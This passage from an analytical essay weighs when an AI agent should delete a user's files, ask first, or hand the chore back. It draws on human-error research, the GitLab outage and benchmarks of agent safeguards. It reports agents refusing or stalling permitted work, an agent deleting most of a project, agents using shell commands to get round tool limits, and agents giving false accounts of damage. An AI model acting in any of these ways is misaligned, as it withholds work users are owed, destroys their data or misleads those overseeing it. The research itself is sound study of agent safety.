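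Most of those errors have little to do with clicking on the wrong file, since people who build spreadsheets also get the logic wrong or leave things out. The closest category, mechanical errors such as mistyping or pointing to the wrong cell, made up 23 percent of errors in one experiment Panko describes and 3 percent in another. Applying both shares to the 3.9 percent average gives a very rough range of 1 mechanical error in 110 cells to 1 in 850, close to the range Boring gives for skilled actions. Panko calls the research on spreadsheet errors "unanimous", but *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* says much remains unknown about which types occur and why.

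People are also worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports that proofreaders catch 81 percent of simple spelling errors and 66 percent of harder ones. People checking spreadsheets catch about 60 percent of errors, and a single programmer reviewing code catches 20 to 40 percent. In the earlier comparison of acting, asking and handing back, a user reading the agent's list was assumed to catch 80 percent of its mistakes. That rate looks optimistic unless the list is short and clear.

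If the user makes a costly mistake once in 10,000 jobs, handing the task back is better than asking when the agent's error rate is above 1 in 1,600. If the user makes such a mistake once in 1,000 jobs, that threshold rises to about 1 in 195. It drops back to about 1 in 390 if the user also catches only 60 percent of the agent's mistakes. A realistic error rate for the user therefore weakens the case for handing back considerably, even when the user is poor at checking the agent's work.

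Panko argues that people notice few of their own errors and so overestimate their accuracy. In one study he cites, the project director worried that drivers would hit the wrong pedal too rarely to measure, but it happened about once an hour. A user's confidence that they would never delete the wrong file is therefore weak evidence that they wouldn't.

### GitLab's deleted database

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes in unusual detail how a person deleted the wrong data. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had a primary database server that handled all the traffic and a secondary that kept a copy in case the primary failed. On the evening of January 31, spam and a background job overloaded the primary, and the secondary fell too far behind to catch up. Engineers had to rebuild the secondary by hand, which meant emptying its data folder and running a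 program to copy everything from the primary again.

The copying program seemed to hang because it was waiting for the primary to start sending data. This is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation clearly explained it. At around 11:30 p.m. UTC, an engineer who suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind tried to empty the secondary's folder again, but ran the command on the primary.

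The servers' addresses differed by one character (db1 and db2). The engineer noticed the mistake and stopped the command after a second or two, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left, according to an earlier incident report by GitLab (2017).

GitLab then found that its daily backups didn't exist. The backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version for the database, and the receiving mail server had rejected the warning emails. GitLab had never turned on disk snapshots for its database servers, and the secondary was already empty. The best remaining copy was one an engineer had happened to make by hand for a test about six hours earlier. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the disks were slow. GitLab permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts, but not the code, which it stored separately.

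The engineer made two kinds of error. Deciding to empty the folder again was a mistake, because leftover files weren't the problem. Running the command on db1 was a slip, which is easy to make when two terminal windows look alike. Nuclear plant staff make similar errors. NRC's *Issue 102 Human Error Events Involving Wrong Unit or Wrong Train* covers 35 cases in which they worked on the wrong reactor unit or the wrong set of equipment, and attributes these mainly to poor labels, training and procedures. The AI agent that deleted PocketOS's live data while working on a test system also confused two environments.

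InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) also lists the engineer's tiredness as a cause, though GitLab's own analysis doesn't. GitLab decided not to ban engineers from running dangerous commands. It planned to make the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using, to take hourly snapshots, and to test regularly that it could restore them.

### How skill and interface change the risk

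Rebuilding a database at midnight differs greatly from clearing a Downloads folder in a file manager. SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, gives a rough idea of how much such differences affect error rates. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), includes its worksheets. An action starts with an error probability of 1 in 1,000, which the analyst multiplies by a number for each condition. Low experience triples the probability, while high experience and a good interface each halve it. A poor interface multiplies it by 10, and a misleading one by 50.

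If at least three conditions make errors more likely, simple multiplication can give a probability above 1. The worksheets then use a correction, where *N* is the starting probability and *F* is the product of all the multipliers:

probability of error = *NF* / (*N*(*F* − 1) + 1)

The table applies these numbers to deleting files. The choice of conditions is a judgement, and SPAR-H was designed for power plants.

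| Who deletes the files, and how | Multipliers | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Practised user, good file manager | 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Average user, average interface | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average user with barely enough time | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Novice in a terminal, clear instructions | 3 × 10 | 3 in 100 |
| Novice in a terminal, poor instructions | 3 × 10 × 5 | 13 in 100 |

The novice with clear instructions is 120 times as likely to make a mistake as the practised user, and most of that difference comes from the interface. HEART gives a similar result. Its basic error rate for changing a system by following a procedure, with some checking, is 3 in 1,000. Bell and Williams multiply that rate by up to 17 for someone unfamiliar with the task, which would raise it to up to about 5 in 100.

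The methods give different estimates of how much experience helps. In a table that Panko takes from Swain and Guttmann, people with less than six months' practice make at most twice as many errors as experienced people, and the difference appears only in more demanding conditions. Those novices had already been doing the job, whereas someone opening a terminal for the first time may not recognise an error message. In the same table, everyone's error rate doubles when stress is very low, so dull tasks aren't necessarily safe.

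These numbers are only a loose guide to who should do the deleting. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in about 1 in 1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks. The practised user in the table makes mistakes less often than that and the novice in the terminal far more often, although a flag in a coding task isn't equivalent to a wrong click. An agent should be especially reluctant to give a novice a deletion command to paste, because the novice will probably run it even if it's wrong, and may also run it in the wrong folder.

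SPAR-H gives immediate confirmation even less chance of catching a mistake. When the same person performs two steps close together in time and in the same place, it treats failure at the second as certain if the first has failed. By that rule, a user who has selected the lease by accident will always click yes in the confirmation box. This is surely too pessimistic for a box that names the file, but a trash folder the user can search days later has a clear advantage over a question they answer within a second.

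### A fair test of people against agents

None of these human error rates comes from people deleting files, so they compare poorly with the rates from tests of agents. A direct comparison would give people and agents the same folders to clear. Each participant should work on a copy of their own Downloads folder rather than an invented one, because people's main advantage is knowing their own files. Some weeks beforehand, they would go through the folder slowly and mark everything they wanted to keep. The researchers would hide this step among other questions, because people who know a study is about mistakes will take more care than usual.

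The researchers would then randomly assign participants to clear the copy in a file manager, clear it in a terminal by following typed instructions, let an agent clear it, or let an agent clear it after they approve its list. They would count the wanted files that were missing and how many of those the participant could restore, and they would time each method. Asking participants again a month later would show which losses they had noticed. With participants' permission, the agent could also clear a second copy of every folder cleared by hand, to show whether people and agents lose the same files.

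Such an experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1 and 2 percent, and about 47,000 in each group if the rates were 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. Researchers would do better to start with people whose folders are large and badly organised, and to count every wanted file that goes missing, not only the irreplaceable ones.

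## Whether an agent can judge its own risk

The break-even rule compares the agent's error rate with that of the user working by hand, but an agent about to clear a folder has neither figure. It has to recognize that a command could destroy something, estimate both rates, and then act on the comparison. Researchers have tested most of these steps in the past two years, but they have hardly looked at whether an agent can estimate the user's error rate.

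### Noticing that an action is risky

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models know about a risk and whether they act on that knowledge. They collected 328 runs in which agents had done something risky in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates the tools, and built three tests from each run. In the knowledge test, a model read a short summary of the run and said whether the agent's behavior was risky. For example, a summary might say that a user's disk was nearly full and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. In the identification test, the model judged the full record of the same run. In the execution test, it took over just before the risky step and had to continue safely.

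All nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98 percent of the time, the identification test 60 to 88 percent, and the execution test only 5 to 26 percent. The gaps between these rates weren't clearly smaller for more capable models, or for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Every run in the tests was risky, so a model that labeled every run dangerous would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The researchers also picked runs in which some agent had already gone wrong, which makes the execution scores worse than they would be on ordinary tasks. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

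Because the models judged risks better as critics than as agents, Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model, called a verifier, review each proposed action before it ran and send objections back to the agent. An abstractor first rewrote the detailed record as a general description, because the models judged risks better in that form. On average, eight models passed 14 percent of the execution tests with ordinary instructions, 45 percent with safety instructions, and 69 percent with the verifier and abstractor. A single round of criticism produced most of the gain, and helpfulness stayed close to its level with safety instructions alone.

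*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still sometimes recognise a risk and go ahead anyway. It tested 20 models on 1,249 situations adapted from records of ordinary tool use with a risk of accidental harm. Each situation stops at a decision point, where the model writes its reasoning and its next action, and a panel of language models grades the two separately. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27 to 40 percent when there wasn't. For general models with downloadable weights, the ranges were 12 to 22 percent and 58 to 83 percent. Models that recognised a risk tended to act more safely.

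There is usually a safe way to clear a Downloads folder, such as deleting only the obvious installers, so the lower figures are more relevant. But Shang and colleagues also changed the situations so that nobody could review an action before it took effect. Of the cases that models had handled safely in the original version, 52.3 percent became unsafe. An action can be safe only because someone has to confirm it first, and many models apparently didn't adjust when that step was removed. An agent that deletes files from a terminal has to make the same adjustment.

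Liu and colleagues likewise found that models were no more careful when they were about to change something. When the models should have held back, they did so on 58.5 percent of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8 percent of tasks that only asked for information. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already returned it to the agent. Three models tried to send a simulated payment of five million dollars, and only an insufficient balance stopped them. The best current agents may well do better, since GPT-6 Astra, released after this study, took no destructive actions in OpenAI's workplace tests.

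### Estimating its own chance of error

An agent can recognise that deletion is dangerous without knowing how likely it is to delete the wrong file. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate whether an agent built on the same model would succeed at each of 100 difficult programming tasks. The models made estimates before the work began, during it, and after seeing the finished code.

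The last two columns of the table give the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A model that guessed would score 0.5.

| Model | Predicted success, after seeing the code (percent) | Actual success (percent) | Telling success from failure, before starting | Telling success from failure, after seeing the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73 | 35 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
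| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 22 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 27 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

A developer can correct overconfidence fairly easily. If a model's estimated chance of success averages 73 percent but it succeeds 35 percent of the time, a simple statistical adjustment brings the average estimate into line with the actual rate, and Kaddour and colleagues show that this works for GPT-5.2 Codex. Correcting a model that gives good and bad work nearly the same rating is much harder, because the adjustment can't add information that the estimates lack.

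All three models did slightly better before starting, though the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that seeing plausible code makes a model more confident. In one case, a model gave a 45 percent chance of success because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong, then raised this to 82 percent after seeing code that looked sound but failed. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence, and also seemed to help Claude and Gemini tell successes from failures. An agent clearing a folder might therefore do better to look for reasons its file list could be wrong than to check that the list looks right.

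In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models act sensibly on estimates of their own chances of success. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The model could complete about half of them, so accepting all or none would earn nothing on average. The models chose roughly rationally given the chances of success they stated, but those chances were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses to accept about half, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior.

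This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that models take risks they can recognise. The difference may be because Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate just before each decision, while the agents in Tang's execution test simply carried on with the task. If so, requiring an agent to estimate the risk before each destructive command could help. The contract experiment also told models immediately whether they had succeeded, whereas an agent that deletes a lease may never find out.

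Models can also persist with tasks they are likely to fail. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept attempting problems they usually got wrong, even after researchers invited them to say they didn't know the answer. Pressure from a user can instead lead an agent to underrate its work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. This over-correction fell by about 72 percent when irreversible actions were blocked until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed again.

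Even a well-calibrated model would struggle to estimate its risk as precisely as the break-even rule requires. Kaddour and colleagues had models estimate their chance of success on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent that is 99 percent sure expects one failure in 100 jobs, about 300 times the break-even gap of 1 in 30,000 for installers that nobody can recover. If it took that estimate literally, it should hand back every such chore, but if it rounded up to 100 percent, it would hand back none. These estimates also don't measure the risk of harm, because most failed programming tasks destroy nothing. A developer could instead measure error rates for different kinds of command, so that the agent would only have to recognise which kind it was about to run.

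### What the agent can't see

In the experiments on self-assessment, models assess their own success, not the user's. An agent could estimate the user's error rate from an average, such as the 1 in 1,000 that SPAR-H gives for an ordinary action. If that were the user's rate of serious mistakes, the agent should hand back the installers when its own rate was above about 1 in 970. The extra effort of doing it by hand hardly affects this threshold, so for a very short job the agent mainly needs to know whether it or the user is more reliable. But a practised user makes far fewer mistakes than a novice, and the agent often can't tell which one it has.

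An agent also may not know whether the user could undo a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue in *Can You Undo It?* that exact recovery requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An agent can tell little of this from a tool's name. The researchers drafted ratings of how reversible various tools are, but when one researcher reviewed 148 of these ratings with help from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could restore the earlier state. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime.

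Some of these gaps are easy to fill, as the table shows for the Downloads folder.

| What the agent needs to know | What it can check | What the user could add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a deletion can be undone | Whether its command uses the trash, and whether backup software is running | Whether copies exist elsewhere |
| How valuable the files are | Names, dates and contents | Whether any of them would be hard to replace |
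| Whether the user could do the job by hand | Perhaps which device the request came from | Whether they are at the computer and able to use the file manager |
| How often the user deletes the wrong file | Very little | Little, because people tend to overestimate their accuracy |

The most useful question is probably "Is there anything in this folder that you don't have anywhere else?" It covers both whether the files matter and whether copies exist, and an answer of "my lease" would change what the agent should do. The user may be able to answer quickly, but if they have to spend 20 seconds looking for a backup, they lose all the time the agent would have saved them.

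A "no" is weaker evidence, since the user may have forgotten about the lease. People can be wrong about backups too, as GitLab's engineers were. If the agent can move files to the trash, it may not need to ask.

### The cost of quitting when unsure

A developer could tell agents to stop whenever they have doubts. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 scenarios, in which the user means well but leaves out something important. One set of instructions allowed the agent to quit. A stricter set required it to quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

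Permitting agents to quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 points. Stricter instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but the effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Quit rate with strict instructions (percent) | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2 | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
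| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8 | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three-quarters of its tasks and remained about as helpful. The researchers think this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible for scenarios designed to go wrong, but we can infer little from it about ordinary requests. Nobody can entirely rule out negative consequences when deleting a file, so an agent that took the strict instructions literally would never delete one.

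Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured how often agents stop unnecessarily by including 24 tasks in which the user had supplied everything the agent needed, including explicit approval. With no special instructions, GPT-4o carried out 19 of them. With a paragraph of instructions to pause before risky actions, it carried out one. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from seven to two, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 11 to 15 and became slightly safer. The effect of the same instructions can therefore depend heavily on the model. When software outside the model checked each action instead, GPT-4o carried out 22 of the 24 tasks, and more of the hazardous actions were blocked than with the written instructions.

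An outside check can also be too cautious. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a program veto any action it couldn't find a good enough way to undo. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service work, average task scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations. Weaker models often improved on airline tasks, but the strongest model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. The scores measure finished work, not prevented harm, so some of the vetoes may have been worthwhile. Even so, vetoing everything that is hard to undo blocks a lot of work that users want.

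To measure both kinds of mistake, Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The 17 models acted correctly 80.6 percent of the time and held back correctly 59.1 percent of the time, and the best model got both halves right in 59.5 percent of pairs. Being good at the tasks didn't make a model better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved at holding back, while the GPT-5 family had become better at acting and worse at holding back, which suggests that progress on this skill depends on what developers train for.

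### What training and tests reward

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers mostly train agents to finish tasks. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident, completed work, and companies track how many tasks an agent finishes and how few turns it takes. They cite web-agent graders that gave a score of zero both to an agent that held back and to one that leaked a user's credit card number.

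A small calculation shows how scoring affects the decision to hand a task back. Suppose a correct job scores 1, handing it back scores *s*, and a destructive mistake loses *d* points. By Chow's rule, with points in place of dollars, an agent with error rate *p* does better to hand the job back when:

*p* > (1 − *s*) / (1 + *d*)

If a test rewards only completion, *s* and *d* are both zero and the threshold is 1, so the agent should act even when it will almost certainly fail. If handing back earns full marks, the threshold is zero, and the agent should return any job that carries any risk. An agent trained that way would learn to call difficult work risky, including the work that users most want help with. A test could reproduce the 1 in 30,000 threshold for a user who never makes mistakes by giving 0.99 points for handing back and deducting 299 points for a destructive mistake.

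Even that scoring might not teach the right behaviour. An agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 jobs should hand these chores back, but in nearly all its practice jobs it would score 1 for acting and 0.99 for handing back. It would probably learn to act long before it first received the penalty. Training would need many more confusing folders than agents normally encounter, along with easy ones so that the agent doesn't learn to hand everything back.

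Rewarding good questions has shown some promise. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, gives agents tasks with missing or contradictory information that they discover only as they work. It scores the share of an agent's questions that address a real obstacle (*P*) together with the share of obstacles it asks about (*R*):

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent that finds all four obstacles by asking 20 questions scores 0.33, while one that asks three good questions and misses one obstacle scores 0.86. Training a mid-sized model with a reward based on this measure improved both its questions and its completed work, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. Agents can apparently learn when to ask questions, which gives some reason to think they could also learn when to hand a task back to the user.

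### A test that counts both completion and trust

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) scored errands such as booking, shopping and writing emails for completion and trust. They work for Wajo AI and were testing the company's own assistant, Fo. They simulated a world of businesses and people, including a user who answers questions but never volunteers information. An assistant breaks trust if it does something the user never agreed to, such as emailing a company when the user only wanted an opinion on a draft. Each test for this is paired with a control in which the assistant should act.

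The researchers ran each of 104 completion tasks, 60 trust tasks and 147 controls three times. They compared Fo with three models given only basic instructions, with Fo without its guardrails (automatic checks on its actions), and with the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

| Assistant | Errands completed (percent) | Trust kept on traps (percent) | Controls passed (percent) | User replies per control |
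|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50 | 59 | 95 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 75 | 94 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 72 | 94 | 0.06 |
| OpenClaw | 42 | 74 | 92 | Not recorded |
| Fo without guardrails | 70 | 88 | 93 | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71 | 94 | 91 | 0.42 |

Fo's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in completion could be due to chance, but its lead in trust is larger. Most of the improvement comes from Fo's instructions and tools, which it keeps when the guardrails are removed. The guardrails added another six points of trust without visibly reducing completion. Fo still tried to send much the same unwanted emails, so the guardrails didn't improve its judgement. They held those emails until the user had answered, and the user had to reply more often, including on controls where the answer was always yes.

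Wajo has an interest in these results, and its researchers designed both the assistant and the test. But they read every violation the graders flagged, and found no clear harms in Fo's 172 trap runs, compared with 15 to 34 for each basic model. The simulated user got 11 percent of its decisions wrong, and the researchers excluded the 32 runs in which an error changed a grade. The traps concern messages, commitments and private details, so the results are more useful for learning how to measure an agent's caution than for estimating how often an agent would delete the wrong file.

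The benchmark counts giving up early as a failure. But Fo can also pass a task to a human assistant who works for the user, and Olieslagers and colleagues propose counting these hand-offs as a separate outcome with its own penalty. They don't say how large the penalty should be. For a chore handed back to the user, it could equal the time the user then spends on it, about 30 seconds for the installers and several days for nine thousand photographs. If the penalty were the same for both, an agent would hand back too few quick chores or too many long ones.

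## Safer options short of declining

An agent with doubts about a deletion can often make the job safer and then do it. If a user asks it to delete fourteen installers from a folder that also holds a lease, it could move the installers to the trash instead of erasing them. If it moved the lease by mistake, the user could recover it after a minute of searching. This is probably the best practical argument against handing tasks back, because the user gets a clean folder without doing the work. How often this approach succeeds depends on how much trouble each safeguard causes the user and which mistakes it doesn't protect against.

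### What a safeguard has to catch

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Agents had done confirmed damage in 158 of them, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. The paper excludes cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, so its collection is more useful for studying agents that exceeded their instructions than agents that picked the wrong installer.

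Overwriting and other unwanted changes made up 44 percent of the harm, deletion 39 percent and leaked secrets 17 percent. Where the outcome is known, 40 percent of the losses were permanent and another 29 percent took substantial work to reverse. Agents mostly carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11 percent of the cases where their reaction is known, they gave a false account of the harm.

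### Lists, the trash and limited permissions

At a minimum, an agent should list the files before deleting them. The user can read fourteen names in a few seconds. The agent should then delete exactly those files by their full paths, because a command that deletes every disk image in the folder could also remove one that finished downloading while the user was reading. The user may not recognise a file from its name, so the agent should ideally include the date and, for an archive, a brief description of its contents.

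Almost the only drawback of moving files to the trash is that they take up disk space until somebody empties it, which matters if the user wanted the clean-up because the disk was full. The trash doesn't preserve overwritten files, and it protects deleted ones only while they stay in it. The agent could instead move the installers to a folder labelled with a date some months ahead. That would give the user longer to notice that the lease is missing, but somebody would still have to delete the folder eventually.

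Limiting the agent to certain folders protects the files outside them. In 42 percent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets. An agent confined to Downloads can't erase the home folder because of a stray character in a command, but it can still erase the lease, which is in Downloads.

Users also remove limits that block work they want done. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Rules against particular commands are even weaker. A rule against the standard delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python, and in 77 reports agents could use shell commands to do what the program's built-in tools did not allow.

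### A file system that can undo an agent's work

A snapshot, a saved copy of the files at one moment, protects against overwriting as well as deletion. Git can take snapshots, but it ignores everything outside the project and any file the user has told it to skip, and it keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete. Some file systems can return a whole disk to an earlier state, but this may also discard work the user has done since.

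*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system, YoloFS, that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides the file from the agent but leaves it on the disk. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS applies the edits to a copy. It records every change in a journal, and the agent can't commit any of them to the disk. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either commits or discards them.

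YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent sees something wrong, it can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another way. This doesn't erase the later states, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake. Each snapshot is only a marker in the journal, so ordinary file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

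If an agent reads a password, restoring a snapshot can't undo that. YoloFS therefore protects files that contain secrets with rules attached to locations on the disk. A rule can allow access, forbid it, permit only reading, or make the agent wait while the user decides. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The rules apply whichever command the agent uses, so it can't get around them by switching to Python.

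To test the design, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a clean-up script also deleted the project's README file and its backups, and a program for checking code deleted some of it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being specifically told to look for it. It accepted the changes in the other three, but the user could still have rejected them before they reached the disk.

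The test had only eleven tasks, all on tiny projects, so allowing for chance alone, the long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 94 percent. In one of the three failures, a script copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, and Claude treated the deletion as a normal part of the job. A clean-up has this problem throughout, because deleting files is the job. An agent that has deleted thirteen installers and a lease will see the fourteen deletions it expected. Only the user's review would then save the lease, and the researchers didn't test how carefully real people review.

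The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, to measure how often each agent needed the user's approval. A program answered every prompt by allowing the action.

| Agent | Tasks completed (percent) | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75 | 2.2 |

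YoloFS roughly halved Claude Code's interruptions without making it less capable. It added little time, taking 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, and few people with a cluttered Downloads folder are likely to install a new file system to clear it. For them, the closest alternative is an agent that moves files to the trash instead of permanently deleting them.

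### When to stop and ask

YoloFS can leave the user's review until the end because no changes reach the disk before then. On an ordinary computer, the agent has to ask before any action that could do damage, and each question takes time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out when an agent should pause during a long task for the user to check its work.

In an initial study, eight people each supervised commercial agents on five tasks. When the result was wrong, they generally went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. In two of the 40 trials, the participant downloaded the faulty document and fixed it by hand because the error was minor. One participant said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

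The model that Zhou and colleagues built from this pattern minimises the expected time to a correct result. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. If each kind of operation takes a fixed time, the expected time from there to the end is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *A* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *g* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*e* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

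Here *c* is the time the check takes, *A* is the probability that every step since the last check was right, and *F*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* was the first wrong one. The sum runs over steps *i* + 1 to *j*. The terms in brackets are the time to inspect each step up to the error (*d* per step), explain the correction (*g*) and have the agent redo the work (*e* per step). *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step onwards, so a program can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last step.

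In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The model used to place checks during the tasks was based on the assumption that the agent would get each step right about 90 percent of the time and a whole task right about a third of the time. People took an average of 229 seconds per task with these checks and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 percent. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the earlier checks. The saving was about 29 percent when the agent made a mistake early in the task and 2 percent when it made one in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made people 4.5 percent slower.

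These results don't transfer easily to a 30-second chore. Participants spent an average of 32 seconds per task on confirmation alone, which is about as long as it takes to clear the installers by hand. The model also includes only time, so the worst result of a wrong step is that the agent has to repeat it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some errors, such as permanently deleting a file, do far more harm, and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. For a deletion, the check has to come immediately before the delete command.

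### Approval by habit

A check protects nobody if the user approves without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that Anthropic said earlier this year that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent by August.

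Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they apparently do read when they can judge what they are approving. But an approval prompt often shows a line of code instead, and even a short line can do much that the user can't see. For example, approving a command to run a setup script means approving whatever the script contains.

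Anthropic also had an outside company run an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding job in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

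The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that removes most prompts. People would probably be more careful with their own photographs. Even so, 13.6 percent is far below the 80 percent in the earlier comparison, where asking was the best choice at error rates between about 1 in 96,000 and 1 in 1,600. At 13.6 percent, asking is best only at error rates between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 6,900. At 5 percent, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should either act or hand the task back.

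The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to testers, including 800 that the testers had approved, and missed only six that they had caught. Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompting but points out that it still lets 11 percent through. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

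When an agent clears the Downloads folder, a classifier should notice a command aimed at the whole home folder, which the user may well overlook. But the classifier has little reason to block the deletion of one more file from a folder the user wants cleared, and only the user knows about the lease. It makes sense for software to check the command and for the user to check one short list of file names, without a string of other prompts beforehand.

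Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. In late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps. Under one rule, which resembles handing a task back, the classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can add their own rules of this kind, so a cautious user could presumably reserve all permanent deletions for themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

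### Browser agents that ask the user to take over

OpenAI's browser agents have the longest public record of leaving some steps to the user. The first, Operator (January 2025), clicked and typed in a web browser much as a person would. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of 100 everyday tasks without safeguards, in which Operator made 13 harmful errors. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

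OpenAI gave Operator three safeguards. It asked before actions such as sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In OpenAI's example, Operator selects every email under one label, tells the user it is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it paused whenever the user stopped watching. It also refused some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and buying or selling shares.

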